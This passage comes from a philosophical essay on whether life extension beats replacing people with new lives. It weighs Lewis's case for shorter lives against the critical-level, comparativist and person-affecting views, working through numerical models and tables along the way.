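Lewis answers that some years are worth more than others. Childhood is partly an investment in adulthood, when people can have love affairs, raise children and appreciate art, and he thinks these goods are worth far more than anything available to a small child. Someone who dies at ten has gone through most of the preparation but enjoyed few of these goods. So early in life, each added year increases lifetime welfare by more than the year before, and by enough to outweigh the flattening of G. Lewis thinks people behind the veil would agree, and would prefer a tiny chance of a full life to the certainty of living only its first millisecond.

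This also explains why most people would rather give another healthy year to a 20-year-old than create a baby who will die at the age of one. Intuitions about adults are less clear. John Broome, whom Lewis quotes, thought that people usually prefer continuing a life to replacing it, but he was unsure whether they would prefer giving a 100-year-old another 100 years to creating a new person who would live for 100 years.

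The reply that lets Lewis avoid Logan's sprint also weakens Singer's case against the drug, because every new person has to go through childhood again. Suppose the first 15 years of a life carry no net welfare and every later year is worth one unit. Over 160 years, two successive lives of 80 years contain 130 units, while a single life of 160 years contains 145, so the long life is better on the total view. It would remain at least as good even if its second 80 years were nearly a fifth less happy than ordinary adult years.

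Lewis expects happiness to fall eventually. He sketches a curve on which welfare rises through youth, peaks and then slowly declines, perhaps levelling off above zero. If it declines far enough, the next year of an old life will be worth less than the average year of a new one, even counting childhood. From then on, replacement is better on the total view as well.

### The best length of a life

Lewis does not calculate the best lifespan. A simple model, which is not his, shows how much it depends on the assumptions. Suppose the first c years of a life carry no net welfare, every later year is worth one unit, and G raises a life's welfare to some power a between 0 and 1. (The square root is a = 0.5.) If T years are available altogether and everyone lives for L years, there is room for T ÷ L people with L − c units each, so

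**V = (T ÷ L) × (L − c)^a**

Making lives longer increases the value of each one but reduces their number. At the best lifespan the two effects cancel, so making every life 1% longer raises the value of each by 1% and lowers their number by 1%. A 1% longer life has L ÷ (L − c) percent more welfare, and its moral value rises by a times that percentage. Setting a × L ÷ (L − c) equal to 1 gives

**best lifespan = c ÷ (1 − a)**

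With c = 15, the results are:

| Power a | Moral weight of the second half of a life's welfare, compared with the first half | Best lifespan | Change in V if everyone lives to 150 instead of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 30 years | −23% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 75 years | −4% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 150 years | +3% |

Someone who gives the second half of a life's welfare 74% of the weight of the first half should be content with roughly today's lifespan, while someone who gives it 87% should want people to live twice as long. Probably no one's moral intuitions are precise enough to choose between those two figures. The last column also shows that the choice makes little difference when the priority is mild. The effects of longer lives on health or income could easily outweigh a change of 3% or 4% in either direction. Lewis's principle gives a strong reason against life extension only if the priority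 is strong, and at a = 0.5 the ideal life ends at 30.

The length of the investment matters just as much. Many children are happy, so 15 years without net welfare may be too high an estimate. If it is 5 years, the best lifespans fall to 10, 25 and 50 years. If childhood is as good as adulthood, c is zero and the result is again Logan's sprint.

### A lifespan of 50 or 60 years

Lewis thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if evolution had given people exactly the morally best lifespan. To find a better one, he considered which gambles he would take in the existence lottery. He might give up a guaranteed 20 years for a one-in-three chance of 60. He was less willing to give up a guaranteed 40 for an even chance of 80, and he would gladly exchange a three-in-four chance of 80 for a guaranteed 60. He concluded that an average lifespan of 50 to 60 years, with about a third more people to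 enjoy it, looked better than the present arrangement. In the model with c = 15, his three choices are consistent with any power between 0.5 and about 0.72, which puts the best lifespan between 30 and about 55 years. Lewis warned that cognitive biases probably distort such thought experiments, but he considered the experiments perhaps the best guide available.

If Lewis is right, the 70 years or so that many people regard as a fair share of life are already too many. He argued that doctors should favour the young even more strongly than they do now. For older patients, they should aim to relieve suffering and treat any extra years as an unwanted side effect. By the most generous estimates he found, medical care adds only about five years to the average life, so he also suggested spending some of the health budget on encouraging people to smoke, drink and eat fatty food. In a footnote, he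 observed that a thoroughgoing consequentialist could consider compulsory death at a set age.

Kuruc and Manley offer a thought experiment that makes these proposals hard to accept. Suppose humans had evolved to stay healthy for 20 years longer than they do. Nobody in that world would take seriously a plan to make people start declining 20 years earlier, and if a virus threatened to do it, everyone would want a cure. This does not refute Lewis, because the virus takes years away without giving them to anyone else. A fairer test would be a virus that cut lifespans from 100 years to 80 and left room for a quarter more people. Most people would still want the cure, but they might be thinking of those who already expected to live to 100. The test gives a less clear answer for a distant generation whose members have not been born.

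Lewis's conclusion also depends on his view that each added decade of adult life is worth less than the one before. He argued that people do the things they value most first, and that most people would rather have ten more years for certain than an even chance of twenty. Neither reason is very strong. Many of the best things in a life, such as a long marriage or the mastery of a difficult subject, cannot come first because they take decades to develop. And people may prefer the certain ten years more from fear of dying now than from any judgement about years eleven to twenty.

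He conceded that if later years are worth as much as earlier ones, or more, the best lifespan is much longer than today's and possibly unlimited. He called this a "show-stopper" for readers whom the lottery does not persuade. In the model, the priority alone keeps the best lifespan finite even when later years are equally good, but small differences in the value of later years change it greatly. With a = 0.8 and c = 15, the best lifespan is 75 years if all adult years are equally good. It falls to 54 if doubling the adult years multiplies lifetime welfare by only 1.87, and rises to 125 if doubling them multiplies welfare by 2.14 because experience and relationships build on one another.

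Lewis also conceded that life extension might be bad in itself but come with treatments for the diseases of old age, and that the package might be good on balance. "If so, then so be it", he wrote. If Gems is right that ageing and its diseases are largely one process, any treatment that slows senescence is such a package.

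## The argument that fewer, longer lives make a better outcome

Many people believe the opposite of what Lewis argues. They think it is better to lengthen happy lives than to create new ones, even when both would add the same amount of welfare, and some would think so even if lengthening lives added a little less. On the total view, the two are equally good when they add the same amount of welfare, so anyone who prefers the longer lives needs a theory on which something besides total welfare matters. Arrhenius examined the main candidates and rejected them all.

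### The average view

The average view is the simplest way to conclude that fewer, longer lives are better, because life extension divides the same welfare among fewer people. But it has very little support among philosophers, and the examples in *Population Ethics* show why. If a world's only inhabitant were in agony, the average view implies that creating a million more people in agony would improve that world, as long as they suffered very slightly less. The view also sets no minimum population size, so one person living alone for 201 good years would be a better outcome than five billion people living for 200.

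On this view, creating a miserable person can even be better than creating happy ones. Suppose ten people have 100 units of welfare each. Adding one person with −20 units lowers the average to about 89. Adding ten people with 70 units each, roughly the welfare of a good life of today's length, lowers it to 85, so adding the miserable person counts as the better outcome. Arrhenius named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. It is especially awkward in a debate about longevity, because once most people live to 200, anyone with an ordinary lifespan pulls the average down.

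Members of the public seem less opposed to judging populations by their average welfare. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who preferred populations with higher total welfare and those with higher average welfare. Participants even thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. So people care about the average, though probably few would keep that last judgement after thinking about what the added people would go through.

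Some philosophers have proposed variable value theories as a compromise. These multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly, so extra people count for less as numbers grow. Having twice as many people live half as long halves the average but less than doubles the function, so life extension is still better. But with very large populations these theories behave like the average view. Their defenders can avoid approving of extra misery by letting only the value of happy lives diminish, but then a good world with many happy people and a few miserable ones could become bad just by growing, with the proportions unchanged.

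### Broome's critical level

John Broome defended a better-developed theory in his book *Weighing Lives* (2004). Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount k, the critical level, from each person's lifetime welfare and then adds up the results:

**V = (w₁ − k) + (w₂ − k) + … + (w_N − k)**

A life with welfare between zero and k is good for the person who lives it but makes the world worse. The theory avoids the repugnant conclusion because, as *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) explains, adding lives that are barely worth living lowers the value of the outcome.

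In the pure case, extension gives n people a welfare of 2w each, and replacement gives 2n people a welfare of w each. The values are

**extension: n(2w − k) = 2nw − nk**

**replacement: 2n(w − k) = 2nw − 2nk**

Total welfare is the same in both cases, but the critical level k is deducted once per life, and extension involves n fewer lives. Extension is therefore better by nk. If n is five billion long-lived people and k is 40 good years, extension scores 800 billion and replacement 600 billion.

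Someone who accepts this theory could also accept everything Singer assumed about old age, including some loss of freshness, and still favour the drug. In the earlier illustration, two ordinary lives contained 1,500 units between them and one long life contained 1,350. Deducting k from each life leaves 1,500 − 2k and 1,350 − k, so the long life is better if k is more than 150 units, the equivalent of only 15 good years.

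But longevity has no special value in this theory. The long-lived people would have the same advantage if they lived for only 100 years and were twice as happy in each of them. Arrhenius points out that critical-level utilitarianism favours concentrating a given amount of welfare in as few people as possible, however they get it. The advantage also doesn't shrink as lives get longer, since lives of 1,000 years are better than twice as many lives of 500 by the same nk. Broome's formula therefore cannot reflect his own doubt about giving a 100-year-old another century.

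Broome supported the argument for fewer, longer lives with the case of a baby whose life is in danger. Most people think it better to save her than to let her die, even if her parents would then have another baby. MacLean agrees that she should live but gives different reasons. She has potential and will soon have goals and projects, and her parents love her and do not think another baby with the same welfare could replace her. MacLean thinks the reasons based on potential and projects become less compelling as people grow older. If so, the example does not support a general preference for concentrating welfare in fewer lives, which would help explain why Broome became unsure when he considered a 100-year-old.

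The British survey in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* can be used to estimate roughly what critical level would fit people's preferences. Besides the 69% majority described earlier, 52% preferred 2 million people living 200 years to 64 million living 100, but only 36% preferred 2 million living 200 years to 8 million living 150. If a year is worth one unit, the formula matches the 69% majority when k is above about 74, the 52% majority when k is above about 97, and the 64% who chose the 8 million when k is below about 133. A critical level of 110 good years would fit all three results, but it would also imply that the world gets worse whenever somebody is born who will live happily to 90, which hardly any of the respondents can have believed. With 198 respondents, the 52% could easily have been a minority, but even the 69% result requires a critical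 level close to a whole modern lifetime.

### A couple with one child

Arrhenius raises a similar difficulty using an example of Broome's, in which a couple can either extend the life of their existing child or have another baby. When the total welfare is the same, extending the child's life is better according to the theory, and most people would agree. In Arrhenius's version, the existing child will enjoy 80 very good years if the couple have no second baby. If they do have one, the new child will enjoy 80 very good years but the first will die at 41.

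| Critical level (good years) | First child lives to 80, no second child | First child dies at 41, second lives to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total view) | 80 | 121 |
| 40 | 40 | 41 |
| 60 | 20 | 1 |

With a critical level of 40, it is better to have the baby and let the first child die at 41. A level just above 41 would reverse this result, but if the first child died at 60 instead, the level would have to be above 60. To reverse it for every age of death, the level would have to be 80, and then a new life of 80 very good years would add nothing to the value of the world.

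The example is a little unfair to Broome, because having the second baby adds 41 good years overall. One might reasonably count those years in favour of having the baby when judging which outcome is better, and treat what the parents must do as a separate question of duty. The philosopher Krister Bykvist, whom Arrhenius cites, suspected that reactions to the couple come mainly from people's special duties to their existing children. But if he is right, Broome's original example loses its force too, since the same duties would explain why the couple should put their existing child first when the totals are equal.

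### Good lives that count as worse than torment

Raising the critical level also worsens the problem of the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose the level is 40. Adding a hundred people who each enjoy 30 good years counts for −10 apiece, or −1,000 together. Adding nine people in torment, with −60 units each, counts for −100 apiece, or −900 together. So on this view it is better to add the nine. Arrhenius shows that however many people suffer, and however terribly, adding some larger population with good lives just below the critical level counts as worse. He calls this the Very Sadistic Conclusion.

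With the level at 40 years, one might at least say that the lives that count against the world are sadly short. Raising it to 70 to protect the couple's first child would make lives of 60 very good years count against the world too, and enough of them would be worse than any given amount of torture. Arrhenius took this as a decisive reason to reject the theory.

The preference for concentrating welfare also applies to misery. With a critical level of 40, one person with −50 units scores −90, while two people with −10 units each together score −100. The first outcome therefore counts as better, although it contains two and a half times as much suffering. Anyone who fears that added years might be miserable has particular reason to dislike this result, because it implies that misery is better concentrated in fewer, longer lives.

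A critical range can remove the worst of this. The theory replaces the single level with a band, say from 0 to 40, and adding a life within the band makes the world neither better nor worse nor exactly as good as before. On one version, an outcome is better only if it ranks higher at some level in the band and lower at none. The hundred good lives and the nine tormented ones are then incomparable, because at a level of 0 the good lives score 3,000 against −540, and at 40 they score −1,000 against −900. *Population Ethics* considers this kind of theory less open to severe objections than its rivals. In this example, the theory no longer implies that the torment is better, but strangely, it doesn't imply that the good lives are better either.

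In practice, the range can also fail to rank the two outcomes, because one would expect small gains or losses in total welfare. In the pure case, extension still wins, because it ties at a level of 0 and scores higher at every other level. But if the longer lives contain 10% less welfare in total, extension wins only at levels above 20, so a range from 0 to 40 doesn't rank the outcomes.

### Counting the harm to people who could have lived longer

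Arrhenius suspected that the preference for extension comes less from the number of lives than from reluctance to make somebody worse off when no one else benefits. He tested this with another version of the couple's choice, in which they have a second child either way. They can extend the first child's life and have a short-lived second child, or leave the first child's life short and have a different, long-lived second child. On critical-level utilitarianism the two plans are equally good, since each contains one long life and one short one. Most people, he thought, would extend the existing child's life. That child would otherwise lose years, whereas neither possible second child loses anything by not being born.

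Comparativism applies this thought to the value of outcomes by subtracting comparative harm from total welfare. In the pure case, replacement causes each of the five billion people who exist either way 100 units of comparative harm, or 500 billion units in all. Extension harms nobody in this sense. Total welfare is the same in both outcomes, so extension is better if comparative harm has any weight.

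A crude version of the view leads to the circle Lewis described, in which each of three worlds is worse than another. Arrhenius avoids it by comparing what each person has with the most she could have had in any available outcome. Each of Lewis's worlds contains 3 units of welfare and one person who has 1 unit but could have had 2. Subtracting that harm gives every world a value of 2, so none is worse than another. But the value of an outcome then depends on the alternatives. Inventing a treatment would make a future without it worse, even if every life in that future went exactly as it would have if the treatment had never been invented. Arrhenius thinks a comparativist can accept this by saying that a future with different alternatives is a different outcome.

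A case with three options is harder to accept. A group of people could live for 200 years, the same people could live for 150, or an equal number of different people could live for 120. The middle option gives each person 150 units of welfare but also counts as a harm of 50, because they could have lived for 200, which leaves 100. It therefore ranks below the last option, in which everybody has a shorter life and no one gains by comparison. Measuring harm by expected welfare helps when the 200-year option is unlikely to succeed. If trying for it gave these people a one-in-ten chance of living for 200 years and otherwise meant that they never existed, their expected lifespan would be only 20 years, so choosing the certain 150 would not harm them. The difficulty remains whenever the best option is likely to succeed.

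### The energy policy

The energy policy described earlier, which lengthens the lives of present citizens and shortens those of the people who come after them, causes more trouble. Take one present citizen and one successor, and let a year be worth one unit:

| | With the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Present citizen | 100 | 80 |
| Successor (a different person in each case) | 60 | 80 |
| Total welfare | 160 | 160 |
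| Comparative harm | 0 | 20 |
| Value on comparativism | 160 | 140 |

Rejecting the policy harms the citizen, but adopting it does not harm the successor who dies at 60. Comparativism therefore favours the policy, and would even if the successor lived for only 41 years. A comparativist can reply that avoiding harm is worth giving up some welfare. Still, as Arrhenius says, it is odd for a theory meant to support longer lives to recommend fewer years of life in total, shared less equally.

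The same feature limits how comparativism applies to later generations, because the cure would soon change which people exist. When two outcomes have no people in common, there is no comparative harm, and comparativism ranks them the same way as the total view. It supports extending the lives of people alive when the treatment arrives, but it implies that, for their distant descendants, 200-year lives are no better than twice as many 100-year lives.

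Kuruc and Manley mention a way round this that the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed in 2012. It pairs people across outcomes as counterparts and treats each pair as if they were the same person. Only the extra people in the larger population have no counterpart. The successor who lives to 60 then suffers a harm of 20, because their counterpart lives to 80, so the two energy policies tie at 140. If the successor lives for only 41 years, the policy scores 102 and loses clearly. Pairing also restores the case for extension in the distant future, because everyone who would live for 200 years has a counterpart who would live for 100. These rankings are more sensible, but they rely on a much broader idea of harm. The successor's complaint is now that somebody else would have lived longer, and it is not clear that this counts as a harm to the successor.

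### How much weight harm can bear

Even when the people with long lives would also exist in the other outcome, adding enough new people can outweigh their loss. In an example from Arrhenius, ten people could have long lives worth 10 units each, for a total value of 100. Or the same ten could have short lives alongside 200 additional people, with every life worth 1 unit. In this second outcome, the ten have 10 units in total but suffer a harm of 9 each, so they contribute 10 − 90 = −80. The additional people contribute 200, which brings the total to 120. Under comparativism, it is therefore better to cut ten lives to a tenth of their value for the sake of 200 people who would otherwise never have existed.

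Any number of newcomers above 180 is enough. Doubling the weight of harm raises this threshold to 270, and every finite weight leaves some threshold. The only way to rule out such trades is to give avoiding harm absolute priority. But then it would be better to spare one person a pinprick on her fifth birthday, even if this meant that a vast future population had lives barely worth living, instead of a different population with excellent lives. So the comparativist view has absurd consequences if it gives harm a great deal of weight, and offers only weak support for extending lives if it gives harm little weight.

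A related theory has the same problem. The "Two-Tier View" in *Reasons and Reproduction* includes reasons to do what is better for a particular person and reasons, of a different strength, to create people who will be well off. Suppose reasons concerning a particular person are twice as strong. The ten people's loss of 90 units then counts as 180, and the newcomers gain 200. The threshold is again 180, because counting a loss twice is the same calculation as adding a separate deduction for harm.

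One could also deny that the newcomers' happiness improves the outcome at all. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a position on which human survival is, other things equal, no better than extinction, and what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. This position removes the newcomers from the calculation, but it is much stricter than comparativism, which still counts everybody's welfare.

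### Recent attempts to justify the preference

Seventeen years after Arrhenius published his objections, Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*, still considers it hard to find a fully compelling justification in the literature for preferring extension. He proposes a new account of why and when extension is better. Because the account applies to animals and to humanity as a whole as well as to persons, it cannot depend on what parents owe their children.

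Unrealised potential might be a broad enough consideration. A person who dies at 100 but could have lived to 200 leaves much of her potential unrealised, whereas nobody's potential is wasted if a second person is never conceived. This would apply even to people who exist in only one outcome, where comparativism gives no further reason to prefer longer lives. But it is unclear how long a person has the potential to live. If it is about as long as an untreated body lasts, someone who dies at 90 has wasted no potential, and life extension has no advantage over replacement. If it is as long as some future medicine could make possible, everybody who has ever lived has fallen centuries short of their potential.

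McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, discusses Singer's claim that persons are not "replaceable", meaning that creating one person cannot morally make up for killing another. Singer defended this partly with a "debit view", on which creating a being with preferences creates a debt, and satisfying those preferences only cancels it. McMahan finds the debit view untenable but argues on other grounds that persons are irreplaceable, although some animals and some human beings are replaceable. His argument concerns killing, and a society that declines to develop a drug kills nobody. Someone could therefore agree with McMahan and still think that a new person's life is as good as a second century of life for someone who has already lived one.

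A fully satisfactory theory may not exist. In *Précis Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2017) describes his proofs that no theory can satisfy a short list of conditions that nearly everyone accepts, for example that a future is better if everyone in it is better off, and that it is better to create lives worth living than lives not worth living. So an absurd consequence is not enough by itself to reject a theory, because its rivals have absurd consequences too. It matters how bad the consequence is, and ranking torment above 60 good years seems considerably worse than the total view's repugnant conclusion, which ranks a vast number of modest lives above a smaller number of splendid ones.

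### Adding years without adding people

If no theory is safe, it is worth knowing whether life extension does well on most of them. Kuruc and Manley argue that it does, because it adds years of life without adding people. If their 20-year treatment reaches ten billion people who would have lived to 80, it can be compared with adding the same number of years through extra births:

| | 10 billion people live 20 years longer | 2.5 billion more people live for 80 years |
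|---|---|---|
| Total view | +200 billion | +200 billion |
| Average view | +20 per person | no change |
| Critical level of 40 | +200 billion | +100 billion |

The critical level does not change the first column, because there are no new lives to apply the deduction to. Extension also does well on views that give priority to people who would exist anyway. Kuruc and Manley think this should matter to anyone who is unsure which theory is right, because the benefit of extension, unlike that of extra births, does not shrink from one theory to the next.

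The argument is persuasive as long as longer lives don't change the number of people who ever live. When room is limited and births fall to match, extension means that fewer people are born. The total view is then neutral, and Lewis's formula favours replacement. The average view, critical-level views and comparativism still favour extension, but each has the problems described above, so the fact that most of these theories favour extension is not strong evidence for it.

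Extension also depends on treating whole lives as the units of value, as Kuruc and Manley acknowledge in a note. Averaging over moments makes the pure case a tie, because people have one unit a year in both outcomes. Deducting the critical level from each year of life instead of each life also produces a tie. Both outcomes contain a trillion years, so the deductions are equal and the advantage of nk disappears.

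They believe that defenders of these theories mean to average over whole lives rather than moments, and they give good reasons. Nobody has settled how long a moment should be, and many of the things people value take longer than a moment. Averaging over moments would also imply that people who popped into existence fully grown and lived happily for a few hours were as good an outcome as people who lived equally happily for a century.

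In one respect, though, applying the deduction to moments gives the more sensible answer. If it applies to whole lives, an extremely dull life can pass any critical level by lasting long enough. At a tenth of a unit a year, it would reach 40 good years' worth of welfare after four centuries. A yearly deduction of half a unit would prevent this, but it would also apply to a woman of 110 whose years are worth 0.4 units each. Each further year of her life would then make the world slightly worse, even though she is glad to be alive and burdens nobody.

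## The argument that living people come before possible people

Many people would say that the woman of 110 should have her next year of life, however it affects the value of the world. She exists and wants to go on living, and nobody is waiting to be born in her place. Several defenders of life extension build on this thought, arguing that people already alive have a claim to treatment and that people who might never exist have no competing claim. They don't try to show that a world of long lives is better than a world of many lives.

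### Saving a life and postponing a death

Harris (2002), in *Intimations of Immortality*, concluded that "life saving" is just a less precise name for postponing death. A surgeon who removes a tumour, for example, postpones the patient's death, perhaps by forty years. A drug that slows senescence also postpones death, so Harris classed it with other life-saving treatments and not with luxuries such as expensive cars. He thought society should provide it to as many people as it can afford to treat, choosing the recipients fairly.

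He thought the decision would probably be whether to treat heart disease, cancer and dementia, with a very long life as a side effect, rather than whether people should live to 200. Refusing treatment would mean telling a patient that she must die at 50 because the only cure would let her live to 300. He also rejected the idea that people's claims expire after a "fair innings" of about 70 years, pointing out that Nelson Mandela had already reached that age when he left prison.

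If saving a life means postponing a death, the same kind of reason supports both surgery and an anti-ageing drug, but it may not be equally strong, since postponing a death by a week also counts as saving a life. Harris held that a life matters because the person living it values it, so someone of 150 who wants to go on living has as good a claim as someone of 20. Most people seem to disagree. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu describes research in which members of the public strongly preferred giving a ventilator to the younger of two patients, even when both would gain the same number of years.

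Harris did not think living people should always come first. He argued that choosing not to create people harms nobody, but that there are other reasons to want new generations, including the pleasure of raising children and the value of fresh ideas. If new generations arrived too slowly, the fairest course might be to agree on a lifespan and make sure people died at the end of it. He called this "generational cleansing" and could not see how a society committed to the sanctity of life could justify it.

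Aubrey de Grey has been less willing to compromise. In passages that Arrhenius quotes, he calls "the right to carry on living" as fundamental as any human right and denies any moral difference between shortening a life and failing to extend it. There might be a population explosion, he wrote, "but the first priority is to end the slaughter". Arrhenius objects that de Grey merely asserts this right, and that denying the moral difference makes everyone who withholds the means of life extension complicit in mass murder. The same premise applies to deaths from causes other than ageing. Money spent on ageing research could have paid for malaria treatment, and if failing to extend a life is as bad as ending one, funding the research instead is as bad as killing the patients that treatment would have saved.

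The philosopher Daniela Cutas makes a more cautious argument in *Life extension, overpopulation and the right to life* (2008). She holds that the right to life entitles people not to be denied meaningful life against their will, and that it forbids discrimination based on age alone. Overpopulation might bring this right into conflict with a right to come into existence, to reproduce, or to have more space and opportunities. She leaves open whether those other rights are defensible, but gives the right to life precedence even if they are. That seems right when others stand to lose only space and opportunities. If crowding led to famine, lives would be at stake on both sides, and giving the right to life precedence would not settle the conflict.

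Han and de Magalhães argue that withholding treatment to keep the population down would use living people as instruments of demographic policy. Health services do ration care, but nobody bans cancer drugs on the ground that the survivors add to the population. The harms of ageing fall on identifiable people now, they write, whereas the claims of future people are "indeterminate and contingent on present choices". If a society had to limit its numbers, they would rather it prevented births than withheld medicine. (De Magalhães is an officer of one longevity company and advises others, as the paper declares.)

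### Why death seems worse than never being born

These arguments assume that a person who dies loses something, while a person who is never born does not. The usual explanation is the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in his essay *Death* (1970). On this account, death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away the good life she would otherwise have had, even though being dead is not unpleasant. The more good life she would have had, the worse her death is. A woman who dies at 80 today may lose five good years, but if a cure for aging could have given her eighty more, her death would be a far greater misfortune.

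Taken alone, the deprivation account implies that the worst time to die is just after birth, when the most life remains. Many people think the death of a 20-year-old is worse. Jeff McMahan explained this in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) with the idea of time-relative interests. On his account, the strength of a person's present interest in staying alive depends on how good her future would be and on how closely memory, intention and character connect her to her future self. A newborn has more years ahead than a 20-year-old but almost none of these connections. A person who is never conceived has no present self, and so no interest in the life she might have had.

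This supports putting the living first, but the support is weaker for the last decades of a very long life. Suppose, for illustration, that the connection weakens by 2% with each year of distance. For a 40-year-old with 160 good years ahead, the first 80 then count as about 40 years and the second 80 as only about 8. When she reaches 120, her next 80 years will again count as about 40. At every age she has a strong interest in not dying soon, but at 40 she has only a weak interest in what happens to her after 120.

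Some philosophers think death is bad because it wastes the effort put into a life. Ronald Dworkin, whom Savulescu quotes, thought an adolescent's death worse than an infant's because it frustrates the investments that she and others have made in her life. He thought death less bad once those investments have been largely fulfilled. Singer compared a life to an expedition up a Himalayan peak, where turning back is worst just below the summit and abandoning the journey is less bad on the way home. Nobody has invested anything in a life that never begins, so these accounts favour living people over possible ones. They also favour a person of 35 over a person of 90 whose work is done, unless the cure leads people of 90 to start new projects.

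Broome's argument that non-existence cannot be worse for anyone relies only on logic. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But had she never lived, Broome writes, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". The philosopher Jan Narveson had made a similar point in 1967 by asking whether a child is happier than he was before he was born. If the argument is sound, a decision not to create someone has no victim. Something of value could still be missing, and Broome, who had a critical-level theory, did not think the argument ruled that out.

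### How much less a new life might count

McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, accepts that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. He thinks it can still be good for her, and he calls a benefit of this kind noncomparative. To find out how much such benefits matter, he compares three ways of adding 20 years of good life:

- An existing person lives to 80 instead of 60.
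- A person who will be born whatever anyone decides lives to 80 instead of 60.
- A person who will live to 80 is born in place of a different person who would have lived to 60.

The existing person and the future person seem to matter equally, since it is hard to see why already having been born should make a difference. Helping the future person and swapping one possible person for another also seem equally good. McMahan takes this second claim from Parfit's example of two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women to prevent disabilities in 1,000 children. The other tests women before conception, so that 1,000 children without disabilities are born instead of 1,000 different children with them. Many people think it makes no difference which programme a government cancels.

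If both judgements are right, swapping one possible person for another is as good as saving an existing person from death at 60. McMahan finds that hard to believe and suspects that most people would too. He looks for the mistake in Parfit's example. Suppose someone arranges the swap and leaves the future person to die at 60. As he dies, that person can reflect that he might have had twenty more years and that this would have been worse for nobody, which McMahan calls "a bitter thought". If he gets the extra years instead, nobody can think that, because the other person who lives to 60 would not have existed if the swap had gone ahead.

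McMahan concludes that noncomparative benefits may count for less than comparative ones, though probably not for nothing. If someone will be born either way, there seems to be a reason to prefer a person who would live to 80 over one who would die younger. Jonathan Glover observed that a policy of picking the best apples is no reason to pick as many as possible. McMahan answers that a person with no reason to pick apples would have no reason to pick the better ones.

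If new lives counted half as much as existing ones, replacement would have to produce more than twice as much welfare as life extension to be preferable. In the earlier illustration of Singer's drug, a new life was worth 750 units and the second half of a long life 600. Halving the value of the new life reduces it to 375, well below 600, so using the drug would be better.

The discount cannot apply to harms in the same way, or there would be little wrong with creating a child whose life was nothing but agony. The good things in a new life must also be able to make up for the bad, because every life contains some suffering. David Benatar denies that they can. In reply, McMahan imagines two couples when there is only enough birth control for one. One couple's child would live for two years in unremitting pain. The other couple's child would live eighty happy years but suffer slightly more pain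 in total. If happiness could not offset pain, the birth control should go to the second couple.

### People who will live later

McMahan's discount applies to benefits for people whose existence is in question. People who will be born in any case count in full, so the discount does not put people alive today ahead of everyone born later. Han and de Magalhães do not distinguish these groups when they contrast actual persons with abstract populations. Somebody will be alive in 2150, and if the cure has left the world crowded and poor, that will be bad for them. Parfit wrote that "remoteness in time has, in itself, no more significance than remoteness in space". Harris agrees. He thinks there is as much reason to keep a poison that would kill people in a hundred years out of the water supply as one that would kill people now.

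If the non-identity problem answers complaints about the cure, it also answers complaints about climate change. A defender of the cure might say that the people of 2150 can't complain about crowding because they would owe their existence to the cure. But a century of high emissions would also lead to different people being born than a century of low emissions, so by the same reasoning those people couldn't complain about floods. The reasoning would excuse even Harris's poison, if the industry producing it had disrupted enough lives to change who was born.

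Han and de Magalhães still want to protect the climate. They argue that people who lived longer would take more care of the planet because they would live to see the results. This gives living people a selfish reason to avoid damage within their own lifetimes, but no reason to avoid damage that comes later. Longer lives also complicate their case, because a child who is 10 when the treatment arrives might still be alive 140 years later. Crowding in the next century would then harm someone who is already alive, so even those who care only about people now living would have to take it into account.

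A better defence separates whether someone is born from how those who are born will live. A person who is never conceived has no complaint, but a person born into a hungry, overcrowded world may have one, even if she would not otherwise have existed. This requires that being badly off can count as a harm even when the person is no worse off than she would have been in some alternative. McMahan suspects that a full account of harm has to include both being badly off and being worse off. Someone who accepts this can reject complaints about both crowding and the climate only by showing that the people affected will live decently.

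On this version of the argument, the case for the cure depends on what happens to births. If births fall as much as deaths do, nobody is born into an overcrowded world, and the people who are never born have no claim against the living. If births stay as they are, the people born later do have claims, and the fact that others were there first does not answer those claims.

### Improvements that lead downhill

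Lewis has another objection to the person-affecting view. In his circle of three worlds, described earlier, each world counted as worse than one of the others because the view compares two worlds only by the welfare of people who exist in both. With slightly different numbers, the same reasoning leads through a series of apparent improvements to a world that is worse for everybody in it. The table gives his figures, treating each unit of welfare as ten years of good life.

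| | Person *a* | Person *b* | Person *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 100 years | 50 years | never exists |
| World 2 | never exists | 60 years | 10 years |
| World 3 | 10 years | never exists | 20 years |
| World 4 | 20 years | 10 years | never exists |

World 2 is better than World 1 for *b*, the only person in both. World 3 is better than World 2 for *c*, and World 4 is better than World 3 for *a*. Yet World 4 contains the same two people as World 1, and each has only a fifth as much life.

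Lewis finds the same problem in a milder view, which gives total welfare ten times as much weight as gains to people who exist in both worlds. Under this view, every step in one series of worlds counts as an improvement, even though total welfare falls from 150 units to 149, 148 and then 147, and both of the original people end up slightly worse off. The series is also a counterexample to a view that counts new lives at half value, if that view is used to rank worlds two at a time.

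Defenders can accept that "better than" can run in a circle, or treat the view as a guide to action and not as a ranking of outcomes. Arrhenius answers that the circle then tends to become a moral dilemma, in which whatever a person chooses, she ought to have chosen something else. Defenders can also refuse to rank the worlds overall and say only that World 2 is better for *b*, World 3 better for *c*, and so on. This is consistent, but Arrhenius thinks it is of little use in medicine, where somebody has to choose.

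Comparativism avoids the circle, but Lewis gives a case in which its ranking changes strangely with the options available. Creating nobody is the worst option at first, but adding another way of creating the same people, no better and no worse than the others, makes creating nobody the best option.

The best reply for Han and de Magalhães is to rank outcomes only by how well the people alive now fare. If *a* and *b* are already living, they exist in every outcome still open, so ranking the outcomes by how well they fare cannot produce a circle. But this leaves out everyone born later, including the people whom climate change will harm. The version of the view that best handles Lewis's problem is therefore the least useful for assessing climate change. It also requires a new ranking every time a baby is born.

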